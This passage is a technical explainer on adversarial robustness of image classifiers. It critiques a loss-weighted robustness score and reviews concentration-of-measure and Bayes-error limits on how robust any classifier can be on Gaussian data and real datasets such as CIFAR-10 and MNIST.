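They derive the measure from the cross-entropy loss, a standard training loss that is small when a network gives the correct label with high confidence. For a classifier with two classes, if the correct class scores s points more than the other, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ). Therefore

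−ln(e^loss − 1) = s

and the measure is simply the gap between the scores. If the classifier is linear, the L2 distance to the boundary is s/‖w‖, so dividing by s gives 1/‖w‖ for every correctly classified input. Errors count as zero, and the average is the accuracy divided by ‖w‖. Apart from its effect on accuracy, the choice of test inputs no longer matters.

For deep networks, the distance is only roughly proportional to this measure. Giraudon and colleagues split 100 test images by loss into an easier half and a harder half. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the mean distance was about 2.6 times as large in one half as in the other, but the weighted scores differed by a factor of only about 1.3. For the digit classifier LeNet5, the factors were 2.2 and 1.2. The weighting therefore removed most of the dependence on which images were tested.

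The measured distances were probably much too large. The method tested up to 5,000 random directions at a given length for a change of label. If the boundary is flat, reaching it along the best of 5,000 random directions in 3,072 dimensions takes a step about 15 times as long as the shortest one.

A more basic problem is that the score depends on the scale of the network's outputs. For the earlier linear classifier with w = (3, 4), a distance of 4 and an output gap of 20 give a score of 4/20 = 0.2. Multiplying the outputs by ten leaves the boundary in place but lowers the score to 0.02, so the classifier appears ten times less robust.

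This conflicts with a requirement that Giraudon and colleagues set for any such score. If two classifiers are equally accurate and one has larger distances at every correctly classified input, that one should not score lower. Under their score it can, because the weights come from each classifier's own loss, and a more robust classifier with larger outputs can therefore score lower. They state that their score meets the requirement, which would hold if the score used the same weights for both classifiers.

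The scale may also have affected the comparison of two CIFAR-10 networks. Adversarial training increased the mean distance threefold, from 2.4 to 7.1, but increased the weighted score sixfold, from 0.25 to 1.49. The most likely reason is that the adversarially trained network had smaller score gaps relative to its distances.

With more than two classes, the measure is zero or negative for a correctly classified input when the correct label has the highest probability but that probability is 50% or less. Dividing by a number close to zero can then make a single image dominate the average.

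Even if these problems were fixed, the score would be unsuitable for judging how exposed a network is to attack, because it is designed to remove the effect of having many inputs near the boundary. A linear classifier gets the same score on any two test sets where it is equally accurate, even if nearly all the inputs in one of them are within 0.01 of the boundary. The score takes almost no extra computation, since it needs only the losses in addition to the distances.

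## Is there a limit to how high expected robustness can be?

For some data distributions there is a limit, and it can be tiny compared with the distances between inputs. If inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions, two random inputs are typically about 78 apart, but a classifier that assigns each of two labels to half of the inputs can have an expected robustness of at most 0.80. Photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution, and when researchers measured the property behind this limit on real images, they found that it allows far more robustness than current networks have.

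Every upper limit on expected robustness needs an assumption about how often the classifier uses each label or how often it is wrong, because a constant classifier has infinite robustness.

### Concentration of measure

In many high-dimensional distributions, almost every point lies close to any set that holds a fair share of the probability. Mathematicians call this *concentration of measure*. For example, in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads has a standard deviation of 50, so it is almost always between 4,850 and 5,150. About half of all sequences have at most 5,000 heads, and we can bring nearly every other sequence into this set by turning over at most 150 coins. That is a small change compared with the distance between two random sequences, which differ in about 5,000 places.

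The same is true of any other set that contains half the sequences, however complicated the rule that defines it. A classifier that uses two labels equally often divides the sequences into two such sets, so nearly every sequence is close to one with the other label.

### The Gaussian case

In a standard Gaussian distribution, every coordinate is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two random points in n dimensions are typically √(2n) apart, which is about 78 for n = 3,072. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) bases its results on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality from the 1970s. If a set has probability Φ(a), then the set of points within L2 distance t of it has probability at least Φ(a + t). This bound is exact for a set on one side of a flat boundary.

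The limit on expected robustness takes three steps:

- If each label covers half the probability, then a = 0 for both. The points within t of label 1's region hold at least Φ(t), so at most Φ(−t) of the probability has label 2 and lies farther away than t.
- The same holds with the labels exchanged, so P(ρ > t) ≤ 2Φ(−t).
- The mean is the area under the survival curve, so E[ρ] ≤ 2∫₀^∞ Φ(−t) dt = √(2/π), or about 0.80.

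The limit does not depend on the number of dimensions. A flat boundary through the centre attains it, because ρ is then the absolute value of a single standard normal variable, whose mean is exactly √(2/π). Markov's inequality shows that a low mean leaves many inputs vulnerable, but the survival curve shows more precisely that at least 68% of inputs are within 1 of the boundary and at least 95% are within 2.

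Most other boundaries give much lower expected robustness than the flat one. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi consider a checkerboard of unit cubes with alternating labels, where each label again covers half the probability. By their formula, at least 95% of inputs in 3,072 dimensions are within 0.001 of a cube with the other label, compared with 0.08% for the flat boundary.

Their theorem also covers other numbers and shares of labels:

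| Predicted labels | Limit on E[ρ] |
|---|---|
| Two, covering 50% each | 0.80 |
| Two, covering 99% and 1% | 2.33 |
| Ten, equally common | 0.47 |
| 1,000, equally common | 0.28 |

A classifier that gives most inputs the same label can have higher expected robustness, because most of its inputs can be far from the region of the rare label. With more labels, each region is smaller and a larger share of its inputs is near a boundary.

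The limit also depends on the shape of the distribution. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) extended the inequality to Gaussians that are wider in some directions than in others. For two equally likely labels and L2 distances, the limit is 0.80 times the largest standard deviation in any direction. If the data vary a hundred times as much in one direction as in the others, a boundary across that direction can be a hundred times as robust as a boundary across one of the others.

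Prescott and colleagues also covered L∞, where the limit for a standard Gaussian is still 0.80. A boundary that depends on just one coordinate attains it. But two random inputs are only about 5 apart in L∞, so the gap between the limit and the typical distance is much smaller than in L2.

### Limits for particular classifiers and inputs

Alhussein and Omar Fawzi had already proved limits of another kind in their 2015 paper with Pascal Frossard, which introduced expected robustness. These apply to any bounded data with two classes, but only to particular types of classifier. The linear case has a short proof when the classes are equally common and the classifier makes no errors. The score w·x + b is then positive throughout one class and negative throughout the other, so the average of its absolute value is half the difference between the two class averages. Dividing by the L2 norm of w gives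 the mean distance, and b cancels:

E[ρ] = ½ w·(m₁ − m₂)/‖w‖ ≤ ½ ‖m₁ − m₂‖

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average inputs of the two classes. If these averages are close together, no accurate linear classifier can be robust, however we train it. In the example with tiny pictures of lines, the limit is 0.1 for four pixels and a = 0.05. The classifier that adds up the pixels reaches this limit, so no accurate linear classifier can be more robust.

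For a linear classifier that makes errors, Fawzi and colleagues add to the limit a term proportional to the error rate, which can make the limit too loose to be useful. In their experiment with handwritten 4s and 5s, the linear classifier got 4.8% of the training digits wrong. The added term alone is at least 0.096, more than the measured mean distance of 0.08.

Their limit for quadratic classifiers replaces the class averages with the averages of all products xᵢxⱼ of two coordinates. Writing C₁ and C₂ for the matrices of these averages, the limit for equally common classes and no errors is

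E[ρ] ≤ 2√(K·‖C₁ − C₂‖\*/2)

where ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The constant K, which is at least 1, limits how unevenly the classifier can treat the two classes. For the line pictures, K can be 1 and the limit is about 2.2, more than twenty times the linear one. The quadratic classifier that detects the line's direction has a mean of 0.71. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples arise because classifiers are not flexible enough for the task. Deep networks are far more flexible than quadratic classifiers and still have adversarial examples, so a lack of flexibility in this sense cannot be the whole explanation.

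Diochnos and colleagues allowed any classifier but fixed the input distribution to strings of n random bits. They also measured the distance to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong, rather than the nearest input where its prediction changes. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of strings, then for large n the average number of bit flips needed to turn a string into one it gets wrong is at most 1.17√n, or 117 flips for 10,000 bits. This limit does not apply to a perfect classifier, because it has no errors.

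*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extended the argument to any concentrated distribution. The paper defines a concentration function α(b), the largest share of the probability that can lie farther than b from a set holding at least half. Suppose that a classifier's error rate is above α(b). Then more than half of all inputs are within b of an error, by contradiction:

1. Suppose instead that at least half of all inputs are farther than b from every error.
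2. By the definition of α, the points within b of those inputs hold at least 1 − α(b) of the probability.
3. The error rate is above α(b), so some of those points must be errors. But then an error is within b of an input that was supposed to be farther than b from every error.

Increasing the distance by a further b₂ reaches all but a share α(b₂) of the inputs. The paper lists many distributions where α falls quickly with distance, including uniform distributions on spheres and cubes, random permutations, and any distribution whose inputs have n independent parts. In the standard examples, if we scale distances so that typical inputs are about 1 apart, the mean distance to an error is at most a constant divided by √n.

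An appendix proves similar limits for the distance to a changed prediction, provided that no label covers more than, say, 99% of the inputs. Because this theorem is more general, its limits are looser. For a standard Gaussian with two equally common labels, it gives a limit of about 1.75 instead of 0.80.

For inputs made of n independent parts, McDiarmid's inequality limits expected robustness. Let a be the average number of parts that must change to reach an error. Changing one part of an input changes the number for that input by at most 1, so the inequality implies that the probability of this number being zero is at most e^(−2a²/n). The number is zero exactly when the input is already an error, so this probability is the error rate. If the error rate is 1%, a can be at most 1.52√n. The pixels of a photograph are not independent, however, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar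 colours.

| Source | Inputs | Classifiers | Distance to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawzi and colleagues | Any bounded data, two classes | Linear or quadratic | A changed prediction |
| Diochnos and colleagues | Uniform bit strings | Any that makes errors | An error |
| *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* | Any concentrated distribution | Any that makes errors, or has no nearly universal label | An error or a changed prediction |
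| Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi | Gaussian, or made from one by a smooth function | Any that is not constant | A changed prediction |

### Why photographs may escape

The main objection to applying these theorems to real images is that photographs may not be concentrated. The two normal distributions from earlier sections, centred at −2 and 2, show how expected robustness can then exceed the limit. With the boundary at 0, the mean distance to it is 2.017, about two and a half times the limit for a single standard Gaussian. Moving the centres to −20 and 20 would raise the mean distance to 20. Each class is concentrated on its own, but the two together are not, because a set that contains one whole class can be far from the other.

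Diochnos and colleagues state that their results do not cover distributions that generate images or voices, and *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* leaves open whether images are concentrated. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi tried to extend the limit to images with a generative model, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. If the list has a standard Gaussian distribution and moving it by a distance t moves the picture by at most L·t, then the Gaussian limit multiplied by L applies to the pictures. For two equally common labels, E[ρ] is then at most 0.80L. If the generated pictures only approximate the real ones, the limit increases by the average distance pictures must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

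They trained generative models with lists of 100 numbers on photographs of house numbers and on CIFAR-10, and estimated the smoothness of each. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of the pictures have an adversarial example, as a share of the average picture's L2 norm:

| Pictures | Theoretical limit | Best ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.36 | 0.014 | not tested |
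| CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 0.00023 | 0.0020 |

On CIFAR-10, the limit is 50 times as large as the distance for the adversarially trained network. The true ratio could be larger, since the measured distances come from an attack. So even if the smoothness assumption is correct, this limit does not explain why existing networks are so fragile.

The assumption may well be wrong. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) objects that the theory needs examples from different classes to be close together in the space of random lists, so it does not apply if images lie on a low-dimensional surface that is not smooth. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi had already reached a similar conclusion by considering human vision. Their theorem covers every classifier, including people, so if people are hard to fool with small changes, natural images cannot come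 from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional. They suggest a separate generator for each class as one way to break the smoothness.

### Measuring concentration on real images

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption directly on image datasets in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). They looked for a region that contains a given share of the images and has as few other images as possible within distance ε of it. A classifier that erred only inside this region would be as robust as concentration allows for its error rate.

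No one can search every possible region, so for L∞ they grouped the most densely packed images into clusters and drew a box around each. Everything outside the boxes was the error region. They chose it using training images and then measured it on test images:

| Images | L∞ radius | Share in the region | Share within the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% | 7.24% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 1.21% | 9.92% |
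| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% | 18.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% | 28.83% |

On CIFAR-10, concentration therefore does not rule out a classifier with an error rate of about 6% and a robust accuracy of about 82% at 8/255. For comparison with a real network, Mahloujifar and colleagues searched for a region containing roughly 12.7% of images, which was the error rate of an adversarially trained network from 2018. Expanded by 8/255, the region contained 29.21% of images, while attacks on the network succeeded on 52.96%. On MNIST, with a radius of 0.3, the expanded region contained 8.28% of images and attacks succeeded on 10.70%. The MNIST network was thus close to the best robustness this search could find, but the CIFAR-10 network was not.

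A better search can only raise the estimated limit on robustness, because finding a region that expands less shows that more robustness is possible. Prescott and colleagues searched among half spaces, which are sets on one side of a flat boundary, such as all images whose pixel values add up to more than some total. The distance from an image to a half space has an exact formula, so this search is faster and needs less data. It raised the robust accuracy that concentration allows on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from about 82% to above 93%. The first-place network on RobustBench has an error rate of 6.3% and a robust accuracy of at most 73.71%, so concentration cannot explain most of its failures.

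These shares also give a lower bound on the mean distance to an error. About 90% of the digits are more than 0.4 from the MNIST region for radius 0.4, so the mean over all digits is at least 0.36. For L2 distances, Mahloujifar and colleagues cite an earlier result by Gilmer and colleagues, who found a region that holds 1% of MNIST and is 6.59 from the digits on average. The adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues found for their digit network were about 1.6 away on average.

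Both papers show only that a suitable error region exists, not that anyone can train a classifier that has it. A learning algorithm may have no way to confine its mistakes to that region. The papers also measure the distance to an error, which can be larger than ρ, particularly at a radius such as 0.4, where a perturbation can turn many digits into other digits.

### When the labels themselves overlap

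Classes can also overlap, so the same input sometimes belongs to one class and sometimes to another. A blurred photograph might show a cat or the back of a dog. The lowest error rate any classifier can achieve on such data is the *Bayes error*. For the normal distributions centred at −2 and 2, it is 2.3%, and the boundary at 0 achieves it.

Overlap limits robust accuracy more severely than ordinary accuracy. In this example, the boundary at 0 has a robust accuracy of 84% at radius 1, and no classifier can do better. If we move every input one unit toward the other class, a classifier that is correct at every point within distance 1 of an original input is still correct after the move. The move leaves the classes centred at −1 and 1, where the best possible accuracy is 84%.

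Expected robustness has no such limit, because a classifier can raise it by giving up accuracy. Moving the boundary to −10 raises the mean distance from 2 to 10, but the classifier then gets half the inputs wrong. Even if those inputs are counted as having zero distance, the mean is 6.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, tried to calculate this kind of limit for real datasets. They blur each class's distribution by averaging it over the ball of allowed perturbations around each point, and prove that this never lowers the Bayes error. On Moons, a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents, blurring raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%. To get a limit on robust accuracy, they then subtract from 100% both the share of inputs that lie too close to the boundary between the blurred classes and the error that remains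 elsewhere.

For Moons, the limit was 85.72%, and a network trained for verification reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 2/255, the limit was 67.49%. The best proven robust accuracy rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, and the network that Melis and colleagues trained for verification in 2026 reached 65.08%, 2.4 points below the limit.

The limit fits networks tested by attack much less well. For the first-place network on RobustBench, attacks with a radius of 8/255 have failed on 73.71% of the test images. If no classifier can exceed 67.49% robustness at 2/255, then at least 6% of the test images must have adversarial examples within 2/255 that every attack has missed, even with four times that radius to search. That is possible, but it is more likely that the limit is too low.

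There are two reasons to suspect the calculation. The first is that its formula weights inputs by the blurred distribution instead of the original one. For the two normal distributions at radius 1, the formula gives a limit of 80.5%, but the boundary at 0 has a robust accuracy of 84%. With the original weights, the formula would also give 84%.

Zhang and Sun also had to estimate the distribution of CIFAR-10 images, which they did by placing a smooth bump at every known image and adding the bumps together. Even tens of thousands of images are very few in 3,072 dimensions, and bumps wide enough to fill the gaps can make separate classes appear to overlap. The closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in L∞, 27 times the radius of 2/255.

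Zhang and Sun acknowledge the objection that real classes are well separated. They reply that taking and compressing a photograph always loses information, and that when people relabelled CIFAR-10 images, more than a third received uncertain labels. So some ambiguity is real, but it seems too small to account for the limit. Zhang and Sun themselves estimate that the Bayes error of CIFAR-10 and a collection of clothing pictures is between 3.1% and 5.2%, whereas the limit for CIFAR-10 implies that at least 32.5% of images must fail. In the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people made errors on about a tenth of the images even at 8/255, which also suggests much less ambiguity.
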